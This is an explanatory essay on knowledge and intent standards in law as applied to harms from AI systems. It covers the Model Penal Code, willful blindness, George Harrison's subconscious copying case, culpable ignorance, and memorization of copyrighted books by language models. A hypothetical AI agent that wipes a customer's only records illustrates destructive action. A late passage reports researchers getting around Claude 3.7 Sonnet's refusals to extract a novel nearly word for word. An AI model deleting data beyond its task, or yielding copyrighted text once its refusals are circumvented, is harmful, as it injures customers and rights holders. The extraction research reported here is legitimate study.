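# Knowledge and intent standards for harms caused by AI systems

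## Mental states in law and why AI systems strain them

Responsibility for a harm often depends on what a person intended, knew or had reason to know, as well as on what they did. Lawyers call the state of mind that a rule requires for liability *mens rea*. Courts developed these rules for people and later extended them to companies. Courts now have to apply the rules to harms in which an AI system took some of the steps, and sometimes no person chose the step that caused the harm.

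In 2018 a self-driving car in autonomous mode hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. As Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* recounts, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the part of the car company or its engineers. They instead charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. Although software was driving, the decision about charges depended on whether anyone at the company had disregarded a risk they knew about, and on what the backup driver would have seen by watching the road.

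### The ladder of mental states

American criminal lawyers usually sort states of mind into the four levels of the *Model Penal Code*: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, wrote the code as a template for state legislatures. Legislatures that enacted the four levels include the New Hampshire General Court, in its *General Requirements of Culpability*. Strict liability is a lower standard that requires no proof of a mental state or of carelessness.

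The levels are easiest to tell apart when the act stays the same. Suppose a technician at a web-hosting company tells an AI agent (a system that takes actions, such as running code, to carry out a task) to clear old files off a server. The agent deletes the only copy of a customer's records, and a statute makes it an offense to destroy another person's data.

| Level | What the prosecutor must show about the loss | A technician at this level |
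| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | It was the person's conscious object to cause it | Wants the customer's records gone and uses the agent to do it |
| Knowledge | The person was aware that it was practically certain | Has nothing against the customer, but has seen that the records sit in the folder the agent will empty |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | Remembers that the agent wiped the wrong folder in two of its last ten runs, and starts it anyway to save an afternoon |
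| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk | Never opened the report on those ten runs, which anyone careful in that job would have read |
| Strict liability | Only that the person's conduct caused it | May have been as careful as anyone could be |

A reckless technician differs from a negligent one in having noticed the risk. For both, the Code requires a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, which is more than civil courts normally require for negligence. Proof of a more culpable mental state always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one. If a criminal statute doesn't specify a mental state, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness. The Code keeps strict liability, which it calls "absolute liability", mostly for minor offenses and for other statutes whose drafters plainly wanted it.

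The law of torts, meaning civil wrongs that one person can sue another for, defines intent more broadly than the Code. The American Law Institute also publishes the Restatements, summaries of judge-made law that courts often adopt. *Minnesota Negligence Law* (Steenson and Wahlund, 2011) reproduces section 8A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, under which a person intends a consequence if they desire it or believe it is substantially certain to follow. So the technician who merely saw where the records were, and would have been happy for them to survive, destroyed them intentionally in tort but only knowingly under the Code. An argument about AI can use "intent" in either sense, so it's worth checking which.

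### Knowing, having reason to know, and avoiding knowledge

"Knowledge" has an even wider range of meanings. The strictest is actual knowledge, which the US Supreme Court defined in *Intel v. Sulyma* (2020). Sulyma, a former Intel employee, sued the managers of the company's retirement plans for putting too much money into hedge funds and similar assets. He had three years to sue from the day he had "actual knowledge" of the alleged breach. The managers had emailed him links to the relevant disclosures, and records showed that he had repeatedly visited the website hosting many of them, but he testified that he didn't remember reviewing them. The Court held unanimously that a person has actual knowledge of a fact only after becoming aware of it, "however close at hand the fact might be." Constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to a person because a reasonably diligent person would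 have learned the fact, was not enough to start the three-year period.

The same reasoning should apply to an AI company whose servers hold millions of conversations that no employee has opened. Under a rule that requires actual knowledge, storing the text isn't enough. *Sulyma* doesn't settle the harder question of whether it matters that an automated filter has scanned and flagged the text.

Two similar-sounding standards, "reason to know" and "should know," fall between awareness and ignorance. A person has "reason to know" something if they already have facts from which a reasonable person would infer it. A person "should know" something if reasonable care would have led them to find it out. Section 12 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts separates the two, and the practical difference is that only "should know" carries a duty to investigate.

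Both "should know" and "reason to know" appear in the law of negligent entrustment, which covers handing a dangerous thing to someone likely to misuse it. Penn State's *Negligent Entrustment* compares the two Restatement rules. Section 308, on letting someone use a thing under one's control, applies to an owner who "knows or should know" of the danger, while section 390, on supplying a thing for another's use, applies to a supplier who "knows or has reason to know" of it. vLex's *Elements Defined* gives the example of a car seller, who may be liable under section 390 if they know the buyer is a bad driver, but may not be if they don't know, and has no obligation to ask. If the product were an AI model, a developer who skipped an obvious safety test could be liable for skipping it under "should know", but under "reason to know" could be liable only if facts the developer already had pointed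 to the danger.

A person may also suspect the truth and arrange not to learn it. The leading American case on this is *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011, full text on FindLaw). SEB, a French company, held a US patent on a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong that carried no US patent markings and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't mention the copying. The lawyer missed SEB's patent. Pentalpha sold its fryers to American retailers, and SEB sued it for inducing the retailers to infringe. Inducement requires knowledge that the induced acts are patent infringement.

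No direct evidence showed that Pentalpha knew of the patent before SEB sued one of its customers. The Supreme Court held that willful blindness would do instead, and gave it two parts:

1. the defendant must personally have thought it highly probable that the fact was true;
2. the defendant must have done something on purpose to keep from finding out.

The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk", which the Supreme Court rejected as too loose on both parts of the test. Knowing of a risk is less than believing in a high probability, and indifference involves no effort to stay ignorant. Pentalpha still lost, largely because the justices could see no reason for withholding the information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later. The technician with the deleted records would meet the test if they strongly suspected that the customer's data was in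 the folder and asked a colleague not to send the file list, but not if they had simply never wondered.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the decision was the first in which the Court let willful blindness substitute for actual knowledge, and the standard could reach every federal crime that has knowledge as an element. Justice Anthony Kennedy, the lone dissenter, objected that willful blindness isn't knowledge. He wrote that someone who thinks a product is highly likely to infringe but concludes that it doesn't can't be said to know that it does. The *Model Penal Code* addresses this situation. It treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, without requiring deliberate avoidance, but makes an exception for someone who actually believes the fact is false. Kennedy also doubted the usual moral argument that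 the willfully blind are as blameworthy as those who know, since their blame may depend on why they stayed blind.

### Inferring a state of mind, and lending one to a company

Jurors can't observe any of these mental states directly, so they have to infer them. Massachusetts's model jury instruction, *Knowledge* (2009), says, for example, that jurors may reasonably conclude that a person knew about contraband if it was in open view in a place the person controlled. The instruction then warns them that this circumstantial evidence must show what the particular defendant knew, and that what a reasonable person would have known doesn't settle the question.

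A company has no mind for a court to make inferences about, so courts use attribution, which means treating the act or knowledge of one person or system as that of another person or a company. In *Global-Tech*, the knowledge was that of John Sham, Pentalpha's chief executive. He knew that products made for overseas markets usually lack US patent markings, and he kept the copying from the lawyer. The Court treated his knowledge as Pentalpha's without justifying the step.

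Some statutes specify when an employee's knowledge counts as the organization's. Under a Maine trust law, an organization knows a fact once the information reaches an employee with responsibility to act for the trust, or once it would have reached that employee through reasonable diligence. Diligence means maintaining reasonable routines for passing along significant information, so a company without such routines can't defend itself by saying the employee never received the information. Some courts go further and add together what several employees separately knew.

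In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay generalize from practices like these. They claim that intent in law has always been a tool for allocating responsibility rather than a report on someone's inner life, and that courts infer it, impute it and sometimes openly invent it. Their best example is contract law. American statutes on electronic commerce recognize contracts that "electronic agents" make while no human is watching, and the decision to deploy the software supplies the missing intent. They conclude that courts can treat what an AI system does as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and attribute it to the people behind the system, without deciding whether the system has a mind or making it a legal person.

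This approach works well for contracts but is less convincing for crimes, because when a court attributes a guilty mind to a company, a human being normally had one. Even when courts combine several employees' knowledge, a person knew each piece. An AI agent can do something harmful that no person knew about, and then there may be no human mental state to attribute.

### What changes with an AI system

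A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, a small piece at a time. Developers make one by feeding it an enormous amount of text and adjusting its parameters, numerical settings that may run into the trillions, until it predicts text well. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Whatever it has learned about the world is spread across those parameters, so an engineer can't look up an entry to see whether it contains a given fact. An AI agent is typically a language model connected to tools. The model writes a command, other software runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. According to Just Security, the same input may produce different outputs on different occasions, and whole systems can have abilities their developers didn't expect.

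Read literally, the Model Penal Code excludes an AI system from criminal liability regardless of its state of mind, because it defines an "act" as a bodily movement and a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or an unincorporated association. But courts and legislatures could change that, and even if they don't, the system's behavior may affect someone else's liability. Three questions then arise, which people often conflate when arguing about AI and intent.

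Some AI systems may have states that work like knowledge. Gervais and Nay cite research suggesting that some systems build internal representations, which are patterns in a model's activity that carry information about the outside world and help it plan. A pattern that carries the information "these files belong to a customer", and changes what the agent does next, does at least part of what knowledge does in a person. It doesn't settle whether the system is aware of anything, and the Code's definitions rely on awareness, using terms such as "conscious object", "aware" and "consciously disregards". Gervais and Nay think the law can ignore the difference between such a pattern and conscious knowledge. Ayres and Balkin, whom they cite, describe AI programs as agents without intentions, which points toward objective standards of behavior.

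An AI system could have a mental state such as intent without a court having any reliable way to detect it. Courts usually infer mental states from conduct, and Gervais and Nay tested an AI agent in a similar way. They gave it a programming job fifty times and introduced missing components, permission errors and corrupted settings to see whether it kept pursuing its goal. Courts treat persistence despite obstacles as a sign of purpose in people, but they can do so partly because jurors know from their own experience what usually lies behind such behavior. Jurors have no comparable experience of being a language model. On the other hand, investigators can rerun an AI system hundreds of times with one detail changed and record its internal activity while it works, neither of which they can do with a human defendant.

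A rule about mental states could apply to the model, the developer that built it, the deployer that put it into service, or the user who gave the instruction. In the example of the deleted records, the developer might know from testing that the agent empties the wrong folder one time in five, the hosting company might have received that report but not read it, and the technician might have heard nothing. The same deletion would then be reckless, negligent or blameless depending on whose mental state the court considers. According to Just Security, the unpredictability of AI systems arguably shields developers from liability for crimes that require knowledge, and the systems' many legitimate uses make it hard to show that a developer meant to help a criminal user.

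Older cases about dangerous animals and products suggest how far a developer's awareness of risk could substitute for intent. In *People v. Knoller*, a California case, two large dogs killed a neighbor of their owners after about thirty incidents in which they had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs. The dogs' intent was irrelevant, but the state's supreme court held that the form of murder charged required the owner to have been aware of endangering another person's life. Indiana prosecutors tried a similar theory against Ford after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They alleged that executives knew of the design flaw, but the jury acquitted the company.

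AI developers are closer to Ford than to the dog owner, because what they know tends to be statistical. If a company has a hundred million users and a failure seriously harms one in a million, the company can be practically certain that some people will be hurt but have no idea who. Read literally, the standard for knowledge, the second-highest level of culpability, might cover that company, but it would also cover any large carmaker. Indiana's prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide, which requires only recklessness, a lower level.

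The model's state of mind can still matter when the law tests a human's. If the agent's internal activity marked the files as a customer's, and the developer had a tool that could have read this, one could argue under a "should know" standard that the developer ought to have looked. That argument is probably unavailable under a "reason to know" standard, unless something had already alerted the developer.

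## Copying without knowing it: George Harrison's song

In 1976 a federal judge in New York ruled that George Harrison, the former Beatle, had infringed the copyright in another song without knowing he was copying it. The judge still had to find that the earlier song was stored in Harrison's mind and that his own song came from it, but didn't have to find that Harrison was aware of this.

### The two songs

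Ronald Mack wrote "He's So Fine", and the vocal group the Chiffons recorded it in 1962. According to Owen (1976), in *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd*, the tune consists essentially of two short phrases. The singers repeat motif A (sol-mi-re) four times and motif B (sol-la-do-la-do) four times. The second time through, motif B has an extra grace note (a quick ornamental note), which makes it sol-la-do-la-re-do. "My Sweet Lord", first recorded in 1970, has motif A four times and then motif B three times, with a different passage of about the same length in place of the fourth. The song also has the same grace note in the same spot.

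Neither phrase was new, and anyone could have used either, but their order was distinctive. Harrison's own expert, the musicologist Harold Barlow, testified that he had never come across one phrase repeated four times and followed by the other repeated three or four times. The grace note made coincidence even harder to believe, as an identical typo in two students' essays would.

The copyright owner, Bright Tunes, also had to show access, meaning that Harrison had a reasonable opportunity to hear the song. This was easy to show because "He's So Fine" had spent five weeks at number one in the United States and seven weeks among the top hits in England, and Harrison agreed that he knew it. On June 1, 1963, it was at number 12 on the English chart while a Beatles song was at number one.

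Harrison said he began writing "My Sweet Lord" after slipping away from a press conference in Copenhagen. He alternated two guitar chords while singing "Hallelujah" and "Hare Krishna", and his friends joined in. About a week later, he supervised the singer Billy Preston's recording of the song in a London studio. The melody took its final shape during those sessions, but Harrison couldn't say when, or who had come up with which notes. The judge, Richard Owen, thought Preston might well have contributed motif B and the grace note.

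Owen questioned Harrison about this for forty pages of transcript and became convinced that both musicians had used the earlier song without realizing it. He reasoned that Harrison tried combinations of notes until one seemed likely to please listeners, and that it seemed so because it had already pleased them in "a song his conscious mind did not remember." No witness could have confirmed this, so Owen inferred it from the songs' similarity and Harrison's access to the earlier one. Jurors make a similar inference when they conclude that someone knew about contraband lying in open view, but Owen was inferring something the defendant himself couldn't have reported.

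Owen didn't need to establish whose memory the tune came from. He noted that Preston must also have known "He's So Fine", and that it was immaterial whether Preston had composed part of the tune.

### Why it was still infringement

The rule that Owen applied was about fifty years old. In *Fred Fisher v. Dillingham*, Judge Learned Hand (1924) had to decide whether Jerome Kern, an established composer of light opera, had copied the repeating accompaniment of "Dardanella" in his song "Ka-lu-a". Kern swore that he was unaware of any borrowing. Hand believed him, partly because of the impression Kern made in court and partly because Kern had little motive to copy. The figure could add little to the song's earnings, while a finding of piracy could hurt his career. But the accompaniments were effectively identical, and Hand could see no explanation except copying. He concluded that Kern had probably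 followed, without noticing, something he had often heard a short time before. This was still infringement, Hand wrote, because the owner's right to stop others from copying "does not depend upon the infringer's good faith."

Copyright infringement still requires copying. A copyright owner can't sue a composer who came up with the same tune independently, although a patent owner can sue an independent inventor of the same machine. *There's No Such Thing as Independent Creation* (Buccafusco, 2023) quotes the best-known illustration, which Hand gave in a later case. Someone who had never encountered Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" but somehow wrote it again word for word would be its author and could copyright it.

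The rule is therefore strict liability, on the condition that the owner proves the material came from the owner's work. Once the owner proves this, the copier's ignorance is no defense. A composer who has never heard the song is not liable, but one who heard it and forgot is as liable as a deliberate copier, although the court may treat them differently when it sets damages.

Harrison's side challenged the rule on appeal. In the earlier cases the copying had come soon after the exposure, they argued, but Harrison wrote "My Sweet Lord" about six years after hearing "He's So Fine". They also argued that punishing subconscious copying brought copyright too close to patent law, since a composer who can't rule out a forgotten memory must in practice write something novel. Writing for the appeals court in *ABKCO Music Inc. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd*, Pierce (1983) rejected both arguments. Harrison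 had admitted hearing the song, and even without the admission its popularity could have supported a finding of access. The court distinguished a 1940 case won by the composer of a similar tune, because there the shared themes were trite, the older song had had very little publicity, and the judge believed the composer's denial of ever having heard it.

### What innocence was worth

Harrison's state of mind finally made a difference in the damages ruling. Owen (1981), in *ABKCO Music, Inc. v. Harrisongs Music*, tried to work out how much "My Sweet Lord" had earned and how much of that was due to Mack's tune. Record companies pay the same royalty for every song on a disc, even though people may buy it for one hit, so Owen used radio play as a guide to each song's contribution. Disc jockeys had played "My Sweet Lord" sixteen times as often as the song on the other side of the single, and it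 made up 70 percent of the airplay for the album *All Things Must Pass*. He therefore credited it with 70 percent of the single's song royalties and, to be conservative, 50 percent of the album's.

| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Royalties from record sales | $646,601 |
| Royalties from public performance, mainly radio | $359,794 |
| Sheet music | $67,675 |
| Profit of Harrison's record company | $1,077,958 |
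| Commissions deducted | −$18,712 |
| Total earnings | $2,133,316 |
| Three quarters, credited to the tune | $1,599,987 |

Owen attributed the remaining quarter to Harrison's words, fame and standing as a musician. He admitted that this division couldn't be measured precisely, but he weighted the tune heavily because it had already reached number one with rather ordinary lyrics. In a footnote he added that he would have awarded the entire earnings if Harrison had copied deliberately, which would have increased the award by $533,329.

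Harrison never had to pay the $1.6 million, for reasons unrelated to his memory. His former business manager, Allen Klein, had bought the claim from Bright Tunes for $587,000 through his company ABKCO and taken over the suit against him. Before the 1976 trial, Klein had also secretly bid for Bright Tunes and given it confidential figures on the song's earnings, which undermined Harrison's attempt to settle. Owen ordered ABKCO to turn over what it had bought to Harrison for $587,000 plus interest. Pierce upheld the order but told Owen to subtract the portion that had paid for certain foreign rights. Judge Cardamone wrote in the opinion for a later appeal that damages were still unresolved more than fifteen years after the finding of infringement.

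Under other rules too, the infringer's state of mind affects the remedy rather than liability. Hand awarded the owner of "Dardanella" only the statutory minimum of $250, though mainly because he thought Kern's song had done it no harm. He also suggested that forgetting might be a defense to a criminal charge, since the criminal provision covered only willful infringement. Under section 504 of the current Copyright Act, an owner who doesn't want to prove losses or profits can usually ask for between $750 and $30,000 per work. A court may raise this to as much as $150,000 if the infringement was willful, or lower it to as little as $200 if the infringer proves that they didn't know, and had no reason to believe, they were infringing. The infringer usually can't get that reduction if the published copy they had access to carried a copyright notice.

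### How little access is enough

Access was easy to show in Harrison's case but not in Michael Bolton's. In 1994 a jury found that Bolton's 1991 hit "Love Is a Wonderful Thing", written with Andrew Goldmark, infringed a song of the same name that the Isley Brothers had recorded in 1964. The older song came out as a single in 1966, peaked at number 110, and didn't appear on an album or compact disc until after Bolton and Goldmark had written theirs. Neither man admitted having heard it.

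Nelson (2000), in *Three Boys Music Corporation v. Michael Bolton*, describes the evidence before the jury. Bolton was 13 in 1966, lived in Connecticut, loved rhythm and blues and sang in a band that covered it. Disc jockeys testified that they had played the song on radio and on television shows that probably reached the area. Ronald Isley recalled Bolton telling him at a concert in 1988, "I have all his stuff." On a tape of the writing session, Bolton asked Goldmark whether the song they were composing was Marvin Gaye's "Some Kind of Wonderful".

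Bolton had offered the tape to show that he and Goldmark had created the song themselves. The trial judge thought a jury could reasonably conclude that Bolton sensed he was borrowing and had named the wrong singer. In Bolton's favor, three experts on the genre, including the Motown songwriter Lamont Dozier, had never heard of the Isley Brothers' song, and copies of *TV Guide* suggested that the television shows hadn't aired in Connecticut. The appeals court conceded that it might not have reached the same conclusion about access as the jury, but found that conclusion plausible enough to uphold, along with the $5.4 million award.

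Once an owner has shown access and substantial similarity, the law presumes copying, and the defendant has to prove independent creation. Bolton's appeal was heard by the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. That court also had an "inverse ratio rule", under which strong proof of access lowered the amount of similarity an owner had to show. The rule didn't help the Isley Brothers much, since their proof of access was weak, but it encouraged owners of famous songs to sue.

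The same court abolished that rule in *Michael Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), a dispute over whether "Stairway to Heaven" copied "Taurus", an instrumental by the band Spirit. The judges said that earlier cases had confused two questions. Access helps to show that the defendant copied something, but no amount of access can prove that the defendant took enough of what copyright protects. The judges also observed that online streaming had diluted the idea of access, because an owner might establish it simply by showing that the work was available on demand. The old rule would therefore have given the most popular works the strongest protection.

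The jury decided access and similarity separately. Led Zeppelin's guitarist, Jimmy Page, testified that he owned the album with "Taurus" on it but denied knowing the piece. The jury found that he had had access to it, but that the original elements of the two compositions weren't similar enough, so the band won. *Skidmore* left the doctrine of subconscious copying intact, and access can still be circumstantial evidence of copying. The decision wouldn't have changed Harrison's case, because the federal appeals court in New York had rejected the inverse ratio rule in 1961.

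### Should forgetting be a defense?

One reason to ignore innocence is that the owner's work has been used either way. Pierce quotes a leading treatise that compares copyright infringement to taking someone's physical property, where an honest mistake is no defense. If you leave a restaurant in someone else's coat by mistake, you still have to give it back. The comparison is imperfect because the coat's owner has to go without it, whereas Hand thought the owner of "Dardanella" had lost nothing at all. The mistake is also harder for a songwriter to catch, because someone who has forgotten a song has nothing like a coat's label to check.

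A more practical reason is that if innocence were a defense, every copier could claim to have forgotten the original, and the owner would rarely have evidence to the contrary. Pierce thought such a defense could substantially undermine the protection Congress meant to give. This seems right, but removing the defense shifts the difficulty to the defendant, who now has to prove that the tune didn't come from the owner's song.

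Buccafusco, a law professor at Duke, argues that this is close to impossible. He compares Bolton's tape with one that the Bee Gees used in their defence in the 1980s, when a part-time songwriter accused them of copying "How Deep Is Your Love". The judges who heard that recording believed it showed the song being created, and it helped the band win. But neither tape could show whether the songwriters were copying unconsciously. If forgotten songs can resurface unnoticed, we would expect a recording to sound like someone innocently working out a melody whether or not they were copying.

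Buccafusco also thinks that courts now, in effect, assume copying when a song was easy to access. He cites a jury's finding that the singer Katy Perry had access to a song by a Christian rapper, although he sees no reason to think that she or anyone else who worked on her album had heard it. (A judge later threw out the verdict because the notes the songs shared were too commonplace to protect.) He adds that courts rarely suspect the person suing of copying. Registration counts as evidence that the owner's song is original, and he found no case in which a defendant had defeated a copyright by showing that the owner had subconsciously copied an earlier work.

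Access is useful evidence when it separates people who could have copied from people who couldn't. Once almost any song is a click away from almost any songwriter, it separates nobody, and the similarity has to support the whole inference. Chance matches also become more common as the pool grows, and Buccafusco cites a 2022 report that musicians were uploading about 100,000 songs to streaming services every day. An owner who sues has picked out one match from that pool after the fact. The Harrison finding survives this fairly well, because an unusual sequence with the same ornament in the same place is unlikely to arise by chance. Bolton's doesn't. The Isley Brothers' expert relied on a combination of five elements that copyright doesn't protect individually, including the title phrase and the fade-out at the end. (For AI models that reproduce their training material, access may be easier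 to establish, since developers can keep records of what went in.)

Some critics fear that liability for accidental similarities discourages people from writing music at all. Haley looked for this effect in hundreds of copyright dockets and in interviews with musicians, and concluded in *Copyright Disincentives* that it hadn't happened. That is reassuring about the quantity of music, but it is little evidence of whether courts are identifying the right people as copiers.

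Buccafusco suggests dropping the doctrine of subconscious copying or, more radically, no longer asking about copying at all. Under the second proposal, courts would ask only whether the new work is different enough from earlier ones. Judges would no longer have to guess what an author remembered, but Hand's imaginary author who independently writes Keats's poem would infringe if the original were still in copyright.

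### Experiments on unconscious plagiarism

Psychologists call this kind of forgetting cryptomnesia. They can study it in a laboratory, where, unlike in court, they know who came up with each idea. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy ran the first experiments in 1989. People in groups of four took turns naming members of a category, such as sports or musical instruments. Each person then tried to recall their own items, and afterward to think of new ones that nobody had named. Although they were told to avoid other people's answers, participants repeated them roughly 3 to 9 percent of the time, depending on the task.

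*Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* summarizes a 2007 experiment by Stark and colleagues in which some participants imagined other people's ideas and others tried to improve them. When participants later had to say where each idea had come from, improving an idea made them more likely to claim it as their own, while imagining it did not. This happened even though the test directed their attention to the source. *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* describes experiments in which people made a similar mistake about physical actions, consistently claiming to have performed actions they had only watched. This makes it less surprising that Harrison couldn't say who had contributed what in the studio.

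These results make Owen's account of Harrison credible, since people do present others' ideas as their own in good faith. They don't establish how often a songwriter does this with a melody last heard six years earlier, which is very different from a list of sports heard the same day. Brown and Murphy also measured how often people repeated an idea they had been exposed to, whereas a judge needs to know how often a similarity between two works is due to exposure, which depends on how often similar works arise without it.

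The judges may also have overestimated how much people remember. Hand wrote that "everything registers somewhere in our memories", a view that Buccafusco traces to Freud. Modern research suggests that people encode much of what they experience weakly or not at all, and that memories they don't revisit tend to fade. Harrison was therefore more likely to retain a chart-topping song he heard repeatedly than Bolton was to retain a minor single he may have heard at 13. People also sometimes mistake their own ideas for someone else's, so Bolton could have asked his question about Marvin Gaye even if he hadn't copied anyone.

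### Was Harrison to blame?

A court can order someone to pay without deciding that they behaved badly, and Owen never called Harrison dishonest. Philosophers disagree about whether Harrison deserved moral blame.

Holly Smith set out one influential approach in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). Her example is a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. The doctor doesn't know about the danger, but would have known after reading a recent medical journal, as a doctor should. Smith separates the earlier failure, which she calls the "benighting act", from the harmful act the person later commits in ignorance. Any blame has to start with the doctor's failure to read the journal. It is less clear whether the injury adds to that blame, since an equally lazy colleague might never treat such a baby.

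Gideon Rosen took this reasoning further in papers published in 2003 and 2004. He argued that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if they are to blame for their ignorance, and that they are to blame for their ignorance only if it resulted from an earlier wrong. If they did the earlier thing in ignorance too, the same test applies to it. Blame must therefore trace back to something the person did while knowing that they shouldn't. Such acts are hard to identify, so Rosen concluded that we should seldom be confident that anyone is to blame for anything. Many harms would then have no one who could fairly be blamed for them, which writers on AI call a responsibility gap.

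Harrison fares well by this standard. There is no sign that he suspected he was borrowing and decided not to ask, as willful blindness would require. He did nothing wrong by hearing a hit song in 1963 or by forgetting it. He had also been working on the melody in a room full of musicians, which answers the possible objection that a professional should play a new melody to a few people before releasing it.

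George Sher thinks this approach excuses too many people. In *Who Knew?* (2009), he describes Alessandra, who drives to her children's school on a hot day with the family dog, Sheba. She leaves the dog in the van because picking up the children has never taken long. Inside, she spends hours sorting out a mess of misbehavior, unfair punishment and bungling administrators. She forgets about Sheba and returns to find her unconscious from the heat. Alessandra made no earlier choice that she knew to be wrong. Leaving the dog for a few minutes was reasonable given what she expected, and she never decided to forget. Yet most people think she is responsible.

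Sher explains this by dropping the requirement of awareness. A person can be responsible for an act they don't realize is wrong if they had evidence that it was, if their failure to recognize this fell below a standard that applied to them, and if the failure came from their own attitudes, dispositions and traits. Alessandra knew where the dog was and how hot the day was. She became so absorbed in the quarrel because of the kind of person she is, perhaps because of the same devotion to her children that makes her a good parent. Sher attributes responsibility to the whole person, including the parts they are not aware of.

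A follower of Rosen can reply that this explains why the lapse was hers but not why it is fair to blame her. At the moment she forgot, she could have done nothing to remember unless she already remembered. Sher's view fits ordinary judgments better and is closer to how the law treats negligence. But those judgments may reflect something other than blame, such as the thought that she ought to feel terrible and pay the vet.

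In Harrison's case, the result of Sher's test depends mostly on the standard. Harrison had the evidence in his own memory, and other people noticed the resemblance once the record was out. Ultimate Classic Rock quotes his autobiography, in which he recalls thinking, "Why didn't I realize?" He wrote that it would have been very easy to change a note here or there without affecting the feeling of the record. He seems to have thought he should have caught the resemblance. But Preston also knew the older song and missed it, which suggests that Harrison didn't fall far below what one could expect of a competent musician. So even on Sher's view, Harrison seems only slightly to blame.

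Harrison's position changed once people started talking about the similarity and Bright Tunes sued in February 1971. From then on he at least had reason to know, and could no longer blame a trick of memory for keeping the money. But his managers had obtained an opinion from Barlow that the suit lacked merit, so he may honestly have believed he owed nothing. By January 1976, a month before the trial, he was offering to settle for $148,000, or 40 percent of the song's American royalties.

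## AI models that reproduce work they were trained on or shown

Judge Owen couldn't look into George Harrison's memory, so he inferred what was in it from the similarity of two songs. With a language model, investigators can search the training text, if the developer kept it, and measure how likely the model is to produce a given passage. These measurements have led courts to ask whether the model itself is an unlawful copy.

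### How a text becomes recoverable

Each training step adjusts a model's parameters to make the next token (a word or part of a word) in some real text slightly more probable. A sentence that appears once usually has little effect, but a famous passage may appear on thousands of web pages, and each repetition pushes the parameters the same way until the model gives nearly all its probability to the correct next words. This is called memorization, which means that the model has stored training material and can reproduce it. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022) that removing duplicates from the training data made their models produce memorized text about ten times less often.

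Researchers test for memorization by extraction, which means prompting a model and checking whether it outputs the training text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues did this in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2026). They gave a model 50 tokens (about forty words) from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, then repeated this throughout each book. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce the next 50 tokens at least half the time for 42 percent of the first Harry Potter novel. The figure was 0.13 percent for *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers suing Meta.

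Reproducing a passage half the time is a demanding standard, because the model has to get every token right. For a 50-token passage, the correct tokens need an average probability of about 98.6 percent. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 50 percent would reproduce the passage less than once in a quadrillion attempts. Chance is therefore a much less plausible explanation here than it was for Harrison's song.

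A failed extraction proves less than a successful one, since a different prompt might succeed or the company may have trained the model to refuse. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested commercial chatbots. After getting around the refusals of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they recovered almost all of the same Harry Potter book nearly word for word. They got only about 4 percent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue, but it may have memorized more.

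### Is the model a copy?

A model can memorize text without anyone breaking the law. The text may be out of copyright or too short to protect, or a defense such as fair use may apply. A model's output can also infringe copyright without reproducing anything exactly, because copyright covers close imitation.

The harder question is whether the parameters count as a "copy" at all. American law defines a copy as an object that holds a work in lasting form, so that people can perceive or reproduce it. According to Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, no American court has yet decided whether a model fits this definition, although more than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI are pending. (Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, has represented Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI in some of these cases.)

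If a model contains a copy of a book, then making the model is direct infringement, and so is downloading it to a company's server, even if nobody ever asks it for the book. Direct infringement requires no knowledge, so it wouldn't matter that the company didn't know the book was there. Fair use might still excuse the copying. If the model contains only information from which it can assemble the text on request, the output may infringe but the model probably doesn't.

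Two European courts reached opposite results within a week of each other in November 2025. In Munich, GEMA, a society that collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT had produced in response to simple requests. The court reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex to match by coincidence, so they must be in the model, and it held that their presence there was a reproduction under copyright law.

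The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. Getty gave up its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. Its remaining claim was that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by distributing the model there. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could be an infringing copy. But she held that it must have contained a copy at some point, and she found that Stable Diffusion never had.

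The courts disagreed less than the results suggest. GEMA had shown the Munich court outputs that contained the lyrics. Getty argued that copying its photographs while making the model was enough, whether or not the model contained them. Stable Diffusion also memorizes much less than Llama does. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues tried to extract 350,000 of its most heavily duplicated training images and recovered about a hundred.

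Neither judgment settled the matter, since the Munich ruling was open to appeal and Smith gave Getty permission in December 2025 to take the question of infringing copies to the Court of Appeal. In July 2026 the Munich court went further in GEMA's case against Suno, a music generator. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court held that the model had copied the songs it memorized, and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some of the original. The comparison is only partly helpful, because an MP3 file plays the same song for everyone, whereas a model may produce a song for one prompt and not for another.

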